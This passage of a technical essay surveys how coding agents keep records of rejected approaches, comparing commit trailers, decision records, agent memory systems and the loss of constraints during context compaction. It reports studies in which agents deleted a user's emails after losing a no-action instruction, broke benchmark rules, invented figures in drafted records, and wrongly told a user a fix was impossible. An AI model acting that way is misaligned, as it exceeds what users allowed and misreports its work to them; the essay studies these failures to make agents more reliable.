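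The first argument is convincing, but the second is only partly right. A commit message will always match the change in its own commit, but the reasons it gives may depend on things outside the repository. If the login server's maintainers change how it cancels tokens, the message will still give the race condition as the reason for rejecting a timer. Context files go out of date too, but a developer can edit them. Changing a commit message means rewriting history that colleagues have already copied, so in practice developers put the correction in a new commit, and the agent has to find both. An ADR works better here because its status line can point to the replacement.

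Lore also works only when there is something to commit. If a developer drops the timer before committing it, there is no change to attach the rejection to. Git allows empty commits, but a search by file path won't find them. Teams that combine a branch's commits into one when merging also have to copy the trailers into the final message.

Stetsenko accepts that ADRs are still the better place for decisions that affect many parts of a system. The ban on 24-hour tokens is one such decision, since it presumably covers every application the company runs. A developer building a different application would never see this application's commit messages.

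Stetsenko proposes testing Lore by having two teams work on the same project for six months, one using Lore and the other using ordinary commit messages. The trial would measure how often agents succeed, how long they take to reach a correct solution, how many rounds of review they need, and how often they propose rejected approaches again. The last measure matters most for negative records. The paper reports no results, so it supports Lore only by argument. With only one team on each side, it would also be hard to distinguish Lore's effect from ordinary differences between teams.

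### The token-renewal case written three ways

The following versions add some invented details to Stetsenko's example. Suppose a developer tried the timer on 20 long exports and two of them failed. The shortest record is a bare ban in a context file:

```
Never renew login tokens on a background timer.
```

A decision record that combines Nygard's parts with MADR's options might look like this:

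```
14. Inline renewal of login tokens

Status: accepted on 12 March 2026, at commit 4f2a9c1
Decided by: web team

Context
Tokens expire during long exports, which signs users out.
The login server cancels the old token when it issues a new one.

Options
1. Renew inline, after a request fails. Chosen.
2. Renew on a background timer. Rejected. In 2 of 20 test exports,
   the server cancelled a token in use. Log: exports-0311.
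3. Issue 24-hour tokens. The security policy forbids this. Not tried.

Decision
We will renew a token only after a request fails.

Consequences
Users notice a short pause when a token expires.

Reopen
Option 2 if the server keeps old tokens valid after renewal.
Option 3 only if the security team changes the policy.
```

The same decision as a Lore commit message is shorter:

```
Stop long exports from signing users out

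Renew the login token after a request fails, then repeat the request.

Constraint: Login server cancels the old token when it issues a new one
Rejected: Background timer | 2 of 20 test exports lost a token in use
Rejected: 24-hour tokens | against security policy
Directive: Keep treating every 4xx error as a possible token expiry,
  because the server's error codes are inconsistent
Tested: One request with an expired token
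Not-tested: Several requests failing at the same moment
```

Now a developer asks an agent to remove the pause. If the agent has only the ban on timers, it might instead renew the token whenever a user opens a page and the token has less than a minute left. This obeys the ban but can cause the same race, because the server still cancels a token that another request may be using. The agent might also choose the 24-hour token, which the ban doesn't mention. On another service, where old tokens stay valid, the agent might avoid a timer that would have worked well.

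From the decision record, the agent can infer that early renewal is risky whatever triggers it, because the race comes from how the server cancels tokens. It can also suggest asking the server's maintainers to keep old tokens valid for a short time. The record also shows that only the security team can allow 24-hour tokens, so a successful test of one would not be enough to permit their use.

The Lore message supports the same conclusion about early renewal. It also explains the broad handling of 4xx errors (those with codes beginning with 4), which the decision record leaves out. The "Not-tested" line marks a gap that the agent should check if it changes the renewal code. But the message doesn't include who can lift the policy or what would justify reconsidering the timer, although the agent could infer the second from the constraint. A team could add both with a custom trailer, such as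 "Reopen-if".

The decision record is more than ten times as long as the ban, so an agent would have a lot to read if it loaded every such record at the start of each session. A team can keep the one-line ban in the context file, along with the full record's number, so the agent can open the record when a task involves token renewal.

### How often the reason is missing

Most instructions that agents receive don't include a reason. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories and found that 6,006 had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in the main folder. Language models split the files into single statements and classified them. In a sample of 992 repositories, weighted to represent the rest, 74.0% of directives (statements that tell the agent what it must, should or may do) gave no reason.

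The instructions in 82.9% of the repositories included at least one reason, but only 10.8% included an incident or other evidence. Prohibitions appeared in 77.8% of the repositories and made up 15.8% of the average repository's directives.

The 74% figure probably overstates the problem. It includes directives that hardly need a reason, such as which command runs the tests, and the share among prohibitions could be higher or lower. It also depends on the models correctly judging whether a statement gives a reason. Zarzycki checked 60 statements by hand, but only for their function, force and subject. Some projects may also keep their reasons elsewhere, such as in ADRs or old pull requests, where an agent might find them if it looked.

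Even so, many of the missing reasons would have been easy to supply. Ghimire and Damian describe a survey of 99 practitioners by Cai and colleagues, in which developers reported changing their rules mainly to correct the AI's errors, usually by adding a prohibition. A developer who writes a rule for that purpose has just seen the incident behind it. Adding "because two exports failed on 11 March" would take a few seconds that day, while reconstructing the reason a year later might be impossible.

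Reasons can also disappear when someone shortens a record. In *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues (2026) give an invented example of a team that stores all times in a single time zone. The team recorded this decision in an ADR on a wiki that the agent never sees. They recommend moving it into the file that the agent loads, as a one-line rule, but their line leaves out the reason. A link to the ADR would help only if the agent could open the wiki.

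### Effort and hollow records

*GADR* (da Silva and Gama, 2026) lists the effort of capturing decisions as one of the main obstacles to ADRs, along with uncertainty about what deserves recording. Stetsenko argues that agents can take on most of this work. An agent that has just weighed several options still has them in its context window, so it can write them down when it commits the change, and a person only has to review the result. That is plausible for options the agent considered itself, but the developer still has to state any policy that only they know about.

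Review takes time too. In *Memory as Infrastructure*, only 47 of 186 proposed dead ends passed review. At two minutes per proposal, a person would need 6.2 hours to review them all, or about eight minutes for each dead end kept. By the earlier estimate, the timer record saves about 1.2 minutes per session, so it would make up for those eight minutes within seven sessions.

A team could add Lore's trailers to its commit messages and keep its usual first line, so it would have less to change. Zarzycki found that 36.7% of the files with rules on commit messages require Conventional Commits, a format in which the first line starts with the type of change, such as "fix". Lore's own first line has no such label.

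A more serious objection is that agents will fill in the fields without adding any knowledge. For example, "Rejected: alternative approach | less suitable" has the right form, but a later agent would learn nothing from it. Stetsenko concedes that people may approve poor records without reading them properly, and suggests an automatic check, `lore validate`. A program can easily check that a reason is present, but it is much harder to check that the reason is real.

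An invented detail is worse than an empty phrase, because a later agent may act on it. Da Silva and Gama's GADR system drafts architecture decision records (ADRs) from meeting transcripts. It extracts the decisions, criticises its own list, and retrieves related material before writing. In tests on meetings of four student teams and one team of senior researchers, it gave more consistent results than simply asking a model to write the records. But in its draft for an online game, it stated that the network should support 500 simultaneous connections and more than 5,000 daily users. Nobody had mentioned these figures in the meeting, and GADR had taken them from another project's ADR that it had retrieved as background.

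In a negative record, a false figure like this could rule out a good option. An agent might reject a simple network design because it could handle only 200 connections, even though the team had never asked for more. Da Silva and Gama found the error by tracing the text back to its source, which is a good reason to link the evidence field to something a reviewer can open.

An agent may make up entries if it treats every field in a template as required. Lore avoids some of this by making all trailers optional. A team can go further and tell its agents to write a "Rejected" line only when they can cite a test run, a log or a person's message.

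## Full session histories or distilled lessons

A "Rejected" line can cite a log as evidence, but often the only log of a failed attempt is the transcript of that session. Keeping the whole transcript preserves the evidence, but also a lot of text that later agents won't need. Agents have less to read if the team keeps only the conclusion, but the conclusion may be wrong, and nobody can check it without the transcript.

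### Four ways to store a failure

A trajectory is the full record of an agent's actions and observations in one attempt. A lesson is a general statement that someone, usually a model, infers from one or more trajectories. A structured case falls between the two and describes one attempt under fixed headings. A system can also store trajectories without conclusions and have a model write guidance from them for each new task.

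Suppose an agent session included the trial of the background timer, in which two of 20 exports lost a token. The four forms would look like this:

| Form | What the store contains |
|---|---|
| Raw trajectory | Every command, edit and log line from the session, including the two failed exports |
| Written lesson | "Renewing a token while requests are running can make them fail." |
| Structured case | The task, the timer as built, the two failures, the likely cause and what to do instead |
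| Fresh guidance | Only the trajectory. When somebody asks for the pause to go, a model reads it and writes advice for that request |

The approaches differ mainly in when the history is interpreted. A model that writes a lesson at the end of a session has no information about later tasks, so it has to predict which details will matter. A model that writes fresh guidance for each new task can tailor it to that task, but has to read the old trajectories every time. An agent given a raw trajectory has to do all the interpretation while working, and the trajectory can be long. The bug-fixing transcripts used in *REM* run from 55,000 to 170,000 tokens, so a single one would take up about 28% to 85% of a 200,000-token context window.

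### Reflexion and ExpeL

*Reflexion* (2023) was an early and influential way to learn from failure. After an attempt, the system turns the result, which may be only "failed" or a score, into a written summary and adds it to the agent's context for the next attempt. The model itself doesn't change. Over 12 rounds, this raised success on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, by 22 percentage points over strong baselines. It also improved results by 20% on questions that require several facts and by up to 11% on short programming problems.

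Reflexion helps an agent retry a task. Lindenbauer, Groh and Schütze point out in *From Knowledge to Noise* (2025) that it discards its reflections once the task is over. A reflection on the failed timer would help the agent finish that day's fix, but would be gone when a developer asked for a related change weeks later.

*ExpeL* (2023) carried lessons over to other tasks. Its agent first attempts a set of training tasks. A model then extracts general lessons by comparing successful attempts at different tasks, and by comparing a success with a failure at the same task. The model can add a lesson, edit it, or vote it up or down, and the system deletes lessons that lose too many votes. Comparing a success with a failure is a sensible way to find out what went wrong, but two attempts usually differ in several ways, and the model may pick the wrong difference as the cause.

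ExpeL could fit all its insights into the context window, but the paper predicted that an agent that kept learning would need a way to retrieve only some of its insights. Later systems added this kind of retrieval.

### Do failures add anything to successes?

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *ReasoningBank*. When their agent finishes a task, a model judges whether it succeeded, without seeing the correct answer. A model then extracts several memory items from the record of the attempt, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the lesson itself. The lessons include strategies from successful attempts and pitfalls from failed ones. For a new task, the system finds the most similar past experiences and adds their items to the agent's instructions.

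The comparison used the shopping tasks in WebArena, a benchmark where agents carry out requests on realistic websites. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent solved 39.0% of them without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes alone, and 49.7% with lessons from failures too. Lessons from successes therefore accounted for about 70% of the total gain. There are fewer than 200 shopping tasks, so the 3.2 points added by lessons from failures correspond to about six tasks. Some of that difference could be chance.

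Adding failures was less effective for two older kinds of memory, both built to learn from successes. Synapse, which stores trajectories, rose from 40.6% to 41.7%, while Agent Workflow Memory, which extracts reusable routines, fell from 44.4% to 42.2%. A likely explanation for the drop is that a routine taken from a failed attempt looks like something to copy unless the system marks it as a mistake.

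ReasoningBank's judging model, which labeled attempts as successes or failures, agreed with the true result only 72.7% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different quality and found similar success rates when the judge was right 70% to 90% of the time, with the best result when it was always right. The system as a whole therefore seems to tolerate labeling errors, but when the judge mistakes a success for a failure, the system may still store a warning against an approach that worked. The agent can often finish the next task some other way, so the bad warning may barely lower the overall success rate.

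### Keeping the failed attempt with its explanation

A memory can include the failed approach as well as the lesson. *MemRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores each memory in three parts: the request, the experience and a utility score. After a failed attempt, a model writes a short reflection on what went wrong. The system stores this reflection with the task and, in the general template, the failed approach.

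In one example, an agent had to change the settings of a remote-login server with `sed`, a program that edits text by pattern. The command left some settings unchanged because their lines were commented out. The stored reflection contains this root cause, a warning against assuming that `sed` will replace commented lines, and advice to uncomment them first or add new ones. This is a good negative record because it is narrow, and includes both the condition under which the approach fails and an alternative, without ruling out `sed` altogether.

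The utility score starts at zero. Each time the agent uses a memory, the system moves its score 30% of the way toward the reward for that task:

Q_new = Q_old + 0.3 × (reward − Q_old)

If success earns a reward of 1, three successes raise a memory's utility score to 0.3, then 0.51, then about 0.66. For a new task, the system first finds memories of similar requests, then ranks them by similarity and utility, weighted equally. About 12% of the memories with the highest scores came from failures, so the agent often succeeded after reading a record of a failed attempt.

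But the score shows only that success followed, and the memory may not have caused it. One high-scoring memory lists as its "root cause" that the commands produced no output, which it also describes as a sign of success. It never identifies a fault, yet 44 of the 48 runs that used it succeeded. Agents without memory already solved 67% of these system-administration tasks, so a useless memory can get a high score if it is used in easy ones. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that when an agent reads several memories at once, the system can't determine which helped.

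Sharing cases between tasks seems to help more when the tasks are similar. The researchers compared the full system with a Reflexion-like version that could learn only from earlier attempts at the same task. Over ten passes through the system-administration tasks, the full system solved 80.4% at least once, compared with 71.4% for the restricted version. On a set of very varied exam questions, the two were about level, at 60.6% and 61.0%. Sessions on one codebase are probably more like the administration tasks, since they involve the same files and tools.

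A research agent can keep a similar record of ideas that failed. *EvoScientist* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proposes machine-learning research, writes the code and runs the experiments. It stores promising and failed research directions, and retrieves the two most relevant entries before proposing something new. A proposal counts as failed if the system can't produce code that runs within a fixed number of attempts, or if a model evaluates the results and classifies the method as a failure, for example because it did worse than existing methods.

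Without the record of failed directions, the system's proposals lost to the full version's on feasibility in 63% of 30 comparisons and won in 10%. However, a model judged feasibility by reading the proposals, and nobody measured how often the system returned to a failed direction. The first rule for failure is also too broad. When the system implemented its proposed method, only about 22% of attempts ran successfully, even after it had learned from earlier work, so some sound ideas will be recorded as failed because of coding trouble. It would be safer to record "no working code after 12 attempts" and leave the idea open.

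### When lessons make an agent worse

Lindenbauer and colleagues adapted ExpeL to software work and got worse results than with no memory. They added lessons to AutoCodeRover, an agent that fixes bugs, and called the result CTIM-Rover. A model drew the lessons from 236 successful trajectories and from comparisons between failed and successful attempts at the same bug. Some lessons were about programming in general and others about a particular project. The agent received all of them at the start of each task, relevant or not.

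AutoCodeRover alone fixed 19 of 45 test bugs (42%). It fixed 18 (40%) when given the lessons and a past trajectory, if one was similar enough, and 14 (31%) when given only the lessons. Even on Django, the web framework that supplied most of the training examples, project-specific lessons alone reduced the rate from 50% to 41%.

Two cases suggest how this happened. In one Django bug, the fault was in a function called `to_python`. The agent with lessons found that function but turned to another, `clean`, instead. One of its lessons, about web addresses, contained the word "clean". When the researchers removed that lesson, the agent fixed the bug. In another case, the bug report named a constant in capital letters, and the agent never searched for it. The researchers noticed that none of the lessons mentioned constants. They added the line "GRANDMA LIKES PASTA", and the agent fixed that bug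 too.

These are single reruns, and an agent can succeed on a second try by luck. The test set was also small, and the agent ran on GPT-4o, an old model. Still, the cases suggest that even a true lesson can distract an agent. The advice about web addresses may have been correct, but its wording drew the agent's attention to the wrong place. A negative record that names a rejected approach could similarly distract an agent working on an unrelated task.

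ReasoningBank did improve results on the same family of bugs, from 34.2% to 38.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different agents and models, but it may help explain the difference that ReasoningBank gives the agent only lessons from similar tasks. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that CTIM-Rover do the same.

### How a faulty lesson comes back

Deleting a bad lesson may not get rid of it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a process it calls error reproduction. A faulty lesson influences an agent's actions, which are recorded in a new trajectory. A model later extracts the same faulty lesson from that trajectory.

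Suppose a memory store contains the false lesson "the login server refuses new tokens while an export is running". An agent reads it, pauses the export, renews the token and resumes the export, which succeeds. Later, a model looks for patterns in successful sessions and concludes that agents must pause exports before renewing a token. If somebody deletes the original lesson, the new one remains. Even if they delete both, the session history remains, and a model could draw the same lesson from it again.

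Lessons about what to avoid seem especially prone to this. An agent that follows a mistaken instruction to do something often finds out that it doesn't work, but when it avoids an approach, its trajectory contains no result that could contradict the lesson.

Wang and colleagues divide the process into three probabilities:

- q is the chance that the trajectories a model reads include one from a session that had a faulty lesson in its context.
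- α is the chance that the model then produces another faulty lesson.
- η is the chance that the system stores it.

The chance of storing a new faulty lesson in this way is q·α·η. With invented values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, that is 10% each time a model extracts a lesson. A system can reduce q by excluding trajectories from sessions that read a bad lesson, which requires a record of what each session read. It can reduce η by checking lessons before storing them. Later maintenance can also remove the new faulty lessons, so errors need not multiply.

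Evidence that error reproduction happens in practice is limited. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson as harmful if agents did at least five points worse on tasks where they retrieved it than on tasks where they didn't. In most of six settings, lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But agents may retrieve certain lessons mostly on hard tasks, which would make both a lesson and its descendants look harmful. Wang and colleagues accept that their figures don't establish a cause.

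In a separate experiment on 30 tasks that involve operating apps, an agent succeeded 23% of the time without lessons, 40% with correct ones and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. The wrong lessons did little immediate damage, but the experiment didn't measure their effect in later rounds.

### Anti-Persistence

Wang and colleagues propose a memory called Anti-Persistence, which keeps what happened and throws away what a model concluded from it. It has two permanent stores. One contains trajectories with their tasks and outcomes, and the other is a log of how the agent used its past experience on each task and whether it succeeded. The agent can use that experience in four ways, or modes:

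- None: the agent reads the retrieved trajectories directly.
- Imitation: a model extracts patterns of action from successful trajectories.
- Strategic: a model turns successful trajectories into a higher-level plan.
- Corrective: a model reads up to five failed trajectories, along with one success for contrast if there is one, and writes rules about what to avoid.

The corrective mode produces the negative guidance. Its prompt specifies rules in the form "do NOT do X because Y", so each prohibition comes with a reason. If the store has no relevant failures, the agent gets no corrective guidance.

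For each task, the system looks up as many as ten similar tasks in the log and gives every mode a score:

score = average reward + 0.5 × √(ln N / n)

N is the number of log entries it found, and n is the number that used the mode, with a minimum of 1. The reward is 1 for success or 0 for failure, minus 0.05 if a model had to write guidance. The average gives more weight to similar and recent tasks. The second term is a bonus for modes the agent has rarely used on such tasks, so that one early failure doesn't rule a mode out permanently. The system also tries the modes in turn during the first three rounds and picks one at random 10% of the time after that.

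The paper works through an invented ALFWorld task where the agent must heat an egg and put it on the dining table. To make the penalty for writing guidance visible, the example deducts 0.20 instead of the usual 0.05.

| Mode | Similar past uses | Average success | Average after cost | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Imitation | 4 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
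| Strategic | 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Corrective | 2 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.19 |

The system picks the corrective mode and retrieves three failures on similar tasks. In one, the agent tried to heat a tomato it wasn't holding. In another, it put a potato on the table before heating it, and in the last, it searched the cupboards for a microwave that was in plain view. A model turns these into three rules: hold an object before heating it, don't put it on the table first, and don't search the cupboards for the microwave. The agent follows them and finishes in six steps. The system then stores the new trajectory, logs the mode and outcome, and discards the rules.

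An error can still come back, because the discarded rules influenced the trajectory that the system kept. Anti-Persistence prevents only the direct reuse of a stored conclusion. Next time, a model has to work out the rules again from the trajectories while considering the new task.

### How well temporary guidance works

Wang and colleagues tested three models on ALFWorld, on a simulated web shop and on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school science experiments. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks, then attempted separate test tasks with its memory frozen. The table gives success rates for two of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, and the average over all nine.

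| What the memory keeps | Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | 41.6% | 51.7% | 53.5% |
| Lessons | 42.7% | 46.7% | 49.0% |
| Both | 33.3% | 56.3% | 49.3% |
| Trajectories, with temporary guidance | 54.7% | 54.1% | 59.9% |

Anti-Persistence came first in seven of the nine combinations. With Gemma, it lost to storing both trajectories and lessons on ScienceWorld, and narrowly to Reflexion on ALFWorld, by 97.3% to 98.0%. Some of its wins were also narrow. With Llama-4-Scout in the web shop, it beat plain trajectories by 46.3% to 45.3%.

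Stored lessons were particularly harmful to the weakest model. Llama-4-Scout solved 29.3% of ALFWorld tasks with no memory, but only 7.2% with ExpeL. ExpeL raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's score from 70.4% to 88.0%. This may be because stronger models are better at ignoring advice that doesn't fit, or because they write better advice.

The most direct test of discarding guidance compared two versions of the same system, one of which stored its guidance for later tasks. On ALFWorld, Llama-4-Scout reached 54.7% when the system discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it kept it. Qwen3-Coder-Next reached 96.0% and 92.7%, respectively. Scores in the web shop were also higher when the system discarded guidance, by 12.3 points for Llama-4-Scout and 6.7 for Qwen3-Coder-Next. This is good evidence against keeping all the guidance a model writes. It doesn't show that repeated errors caused the lower scores,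 because old guidance may also have cluttered the context with irrelevant advice.

Checking lessons before storing them helped somewhat. When GPT-5.5 reviewed each one, success with a lessons-only memory in the web shop rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when the researchers added the approved lessons to Anti-Persistence, its success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. Deleting lessons with poor track records helped less. AutoRefine, a method that regularly removes the lowest-scoring fifth, beat plain stored lessons in only one of six settings, although it also differs from them in other ways.

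Anti-Persistence needed slightly fewer model calls per task than trajectories alone (about 9.3 versus 9.5), even though it involves writing new guidance each time. The agent sometimes skipped the guidance, and in some settings it finished in fewer steps. The number of calls is only a rough measure of compute, since a call that reads five long trajectories uses far more than one that reads a short note.

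The results also give little evidence of how useful it is to learn from failures in particular. Agents chose the corrective mode for 14% to 29% of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark. When the researchers restricted Qwen3-Coder-Next to a single mode, strategic guidance was best on ALFWorld and imitation was best in the web shop, but choosing among all four modes beat both.

None of the three main benchmarks involves a team's codebase, where many rejections are people's decisions. Like any log of what worked, Anti-Persistence could store a session as successful even though it used the forbidden 24-hour token, and its imitation mode could then recommend that fix. The case for discarding a model's guesses doesn't apply to a ban, because a ban is an instruction. A team could make its agents' lessons temporary and still keep permanent records of prohibitions and rejected alternatives.

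### REM's three decisions

*REM* uses real bugs to test an approach between full session histories and distilled lessons. The system stores a short case and controls how long the agent sees the details. The method depends on deciding what to store, when to recall it, and what to forget.

For each past session, the system stores a four-part document of about 270 tokens. The parts describe where the fault was, what caused it, how the agent fixed it and how the agent checked the fix. The system also keeps a longer record of the edits and checks.

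At the start of a new task, the agent reads the most relevant short document. It sees the longer record only when one of its tests or checks fails for the first time. The system keeps the short document but removes the longer record after one turn, so that another session's solution doesn't influence the rest of the work.

Over three runs of 99 tasks each, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 27.6% of the bugs with REM, compared with 24.9% without memory, at 17% lower cost. REM was ahead in all three runs, but the difference in bugs fixed could easily be chance (p = 0.22). With the short document alone, the agent fixed 26.9%, so the longer record added little. Leaving that record in the context after the agent had seen it reduced the rate to 24.9%, the same as with no memory.

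The form of the stored experience seemed to matter more than finding the right session. When the researchers gave the agent the correct past session as a raw transcript, it fixed 24 bugs, compared with 23 without memory in the same run. The transcript also raised the cost per task by 70%. An ordinary summary of the correct session did not change the number of fixes. One reason may be that agents used little of what they read. They later mentioned about 27% of the file and function names in a raw transcript, 46% of those in the summary, and 69% of those in REM's document.

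The researchers tested five models, and the two strongest did worse with every kind of memory than without it. Claude Opus 4.8 fixed 47.5% of the bugs without memory and 39.4% with the kind of memory that gave its worst result. Each model had only one run, but a team with a strong model would be wise to compare results with and without memory before turning it on for everyone.

REM has an important gap in recording rejected approaches, because its short document describes the solution and deliberately leaves out the search that led to it, including the dead ends. A session that tried the timer and then settled on inline renewal would produce a document about inline renewal. A team could add a heading for rejected approaches, but no evidence yet shows that this would fix more bugs. A version that included cautions, written from the correct past session, fixed 26 bugs in its single run, compared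 with 27 for REM's ordinary document in the first of its three runs.

### Should agents search old transcripts?

Practitioners disagree about whether transcripts are worth searching. Supporters point out that coding agents already save them, so nobody has to write or maintain them, and that they include the approaches that failed before one worked. A small program can translate the transcripts of different agents into one format and show them as a read-only folder inside the project. An agent can then search the folder with the same tools it uses for code. The folder takes up no room in the context window until the agent opens a file, and later sessions can't change the transcripts.

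This would suit the afternoon spent on the timer, which left no commit. An agent that searched the folder for "token" might find the session and see the failed exports. But it would have to think of searching, and a team using Claude Code would have to change the 30-day limit on keeping transcripts. Transcripts may also contain passwords or personal data, which is another reason to limit what agents read from them.

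The opposing view comes from theahura (2026), in *Agentics*, a post in the newsletter 12 Grams of Carbon. After many months of tests, theahura's team found that letting agents search earlier sessions did not help on software tasks, and suspected that it made the agents slightly worse. The team already had its agents write detailed commit messages, pull request descriptions and documentation, and told them to read these before changing code. The project therefore already contained what was worth keeping from each session, and searching the transcripts mostly turned up what the agents had chosen to leave out.

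The same team has bots that review each week's work and propose changes to the agents' standing instructions. A person must approve every change, and the team accepts fewer than 20% of the proposals. theahura also reports that in thousands of sessions, they have never seen an agent remove outdated material from its own context, and argues that agents treat whatever they find there as intentional. If so, a random choice in one session can become a rule for all later sessions.

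The post gives no success rates or test details, so it is hard to know how large an effect the team could have missed. theahura's company also sells agent products, but it had earlier built a product around session transcripts, so it had good reason to hope for the opposite result. The finding also fits REM's result that raw transcripts cost more and fixed no more bugs.

Both sides can be right because they assume different things about a project's other records. If a team's commit messages already record that the timer failed and why, searching old sessions will add little. If nobody wrote that down, the transcript may be the only record of it. Neither side reports how often agents retried a rejected approach, with or without access to the transcripts.

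A team can also keep a transcript as evidence without asking agents to search for it. The "Rejected" line for the timer could end with the ID of the session in which the two exports failed. Most agents would read only that line, but an agent with reason to doubt it, such as a change to the login server, could open the transcript and see exactly what the developer had tested.

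## Getting the record to the agent before it chooses

Even an exact explanation of why the timer failed can't help unless it is in the agent's context window when the agent chooses an approach. If the agent learned about the failure earlier in the same session, compaction may remove the explanation. If the record is in a file or a memory store, the agent may read it only after choosing the timer, or not at all.

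### What summaries leave out

Compaction happens within a session, but its effect is like starting a new one. The agent continues from a shorter text, which may omit an approach that somebody ruled out an hour earlier. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) measured these losses in benchmark runs and real coding sessions.

The benchmark was ProgramBench, in which an agent must write its own version of a program that it can run but not read. The task prompt forbids the agent to copy the original into its submission, use the internet, or base its version on the original or wrap it. These rules appear once, in the first message. Each summary replaces the whole conversation, including that message, so a rule stays in the agent's context only if the summary restates it.

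On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65, even though the instructions for writing the summary included an explicit requirement to keep constraints that should persist. The agent writes each summary from the previous one, so a rule dropped from one summary is also missing from later ones.

| Model | Summaries missing all three rules | Summaries missing at least one | Average number of rules missing |
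|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 43% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 90% | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 80% | 99% | 2.73 |

Part of the rise over time probably comes from the mix of models. With compaction set at 160,000 tokens, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about 28 times per run and Claude Opus 4.6 about five times, so the later averages mostly reflect the models that lose the most rules. Newer models have replaced all three models, and the large differences among those three suggest that current figures could be much lower.

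The study gives no evidence that the missing rules caused cheating. Some agents did break the rules, but they started before the first compaction.

Salle and colleagues studied 44 real conversations between users and coding agents. A model listed 269 constraints that the users had stated before a compaction, and another model call checked whether the next summary included them. It found 81% of the constraints in the summaries, while a judge from a different model family found 75.5%. The summaries dropped 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions on how to work and 36.8% of the limits on what the agent could change or do, such as "don't touch X".

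These are losses from a single compaction. If each one independently dropped 36.8% of such limits, only about a quarter would survive three.

### Why prohibitions are easier to lose

After compaction, as in a new session, an agent can reread the files to see what it has built, but the files don't contain the ban on 24-hour tokens.

Salle and colleagues suggest a further reason, which they did not test. A model writing a summary may focus on what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without a prohibition, though perhaps incorrectly.

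This also means that a team that only checks whether its agents finish their tasks would not notice the loss. On the benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction happened at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000.

An agent can violate a prohibition that is still in its context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found that over long conversations, models kept following requirements but became less reliable at following prohibitions. A required phrase reappears in the model's own replies, which may remind it of the instruction, but avoiding a phrase leaves no such reminder. The paper considers this only part of the cause and gives more weight to the growing amount of text that competes with the original instruction for the model's attention.

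### The 17% figure

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier result that looks much worse, with only 17% of users' constraints surviving compaction on average. The researchers inserted a constraint at the start of a history of about 100,000 tokens, shortened the history with a compaction method, and checked whether the constraint was still there. Salle and colleagues cite this work as COMPINT, though its test suite is now called CONPACT.

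The gap between 17% and 81% has several causes. The summaries came mostly from small open-weight models, and two of the tested methods, which don't use a model to write a summary, preserved almost nothing. GPT-5.4-mini, the only proprietary model, kept from 6.7% to 98%, depending on the kind of history. The histories were also artificial. Those made from chats joined about 128 separate conversations, so a constraint from the first had little to do with the rest. The 269 constraints in the real sessions included many feature requirements, which survive easily.

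The figure was also low with real histories. When the researchers used 126 constraints from GitHub issues and the agent sessions that had worked on those issues, no method kept more than 28.6%. More constraints survived in shorter histories. In one set of agent sessions, about 90% survived when the history was only 10,000 tokens long.

CONPACT also includes an experiment on what happens after a constraint is lost. An agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, had to suggest emails to delete, and the user told it not to act without permission. Before compaction, it deleted no emails in any of 100 sessions. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30 of them. The instruction was missing from the summary in 75 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with two of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction (8%).

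Restating the instruction straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. So losing the instruction explains most of the damage, but an agent may still break an instruction it has received. The 100 sessions came from 20 random seeds, each with five versions of the message to continue, so they are not 100 independent trials.

### How one settled decision came undone

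Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, followed a single decision through compaction. A user of Pi, an open-source coding agent, asked why text copied from its window contained stray spaces and line breaks, and requested an extension to fix this. The agent, running on the small open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, worked out that an extension could reach Pi's own copy function and decided to do that. Its context filled up before it had written any of the extension. After compaction, it built a workaround and told the user that the direct fix was impossible.

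The researchers saved the session as it stood just before compaction, then ran it forward many times:

| What happened to the history | Runs that kept to the decision |
|---|---|
| No compaction | 15 of 15 |
| TC, which keeps everything the agent wrote to the user, in order, but removes tool outputs and reasoning | 24 of 35 |
| pi-vcc, which uses fixed rules to assemble a digest | 12 of 35 |
| Pi's default, a summary written by the model | 13 of 35 |

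With a newer model, GPT-6.1 Terra, a version of TC kept the decision in 14 of 20 runs, while Pi's default never did.

In most of the failed runs, the agent returned to a doubt it had already resolved. Agents without compaction sometimes raised the same doubt, but their context also contained the answer, so they soon moved on. Similarly, an agent that had tested and rejected the timer would see it as a new idea if the summary kept the complaint about the pause but not the two failed exports.

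A summary can also invent a restriction, as when 26 of Pi's 35 default summaries flatly stated that the direct fix was impossible.

Woolford and Suzuki picked this single case because compaction had gone wrong in it, so the rates don't indicate how often agents lose decisions in general. Woolford also designed TC. The 15 out of 15 without compaction is still a useful comparison because it shows the model wasn't just changing its choice at random.

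### Keeping rules out of the summary

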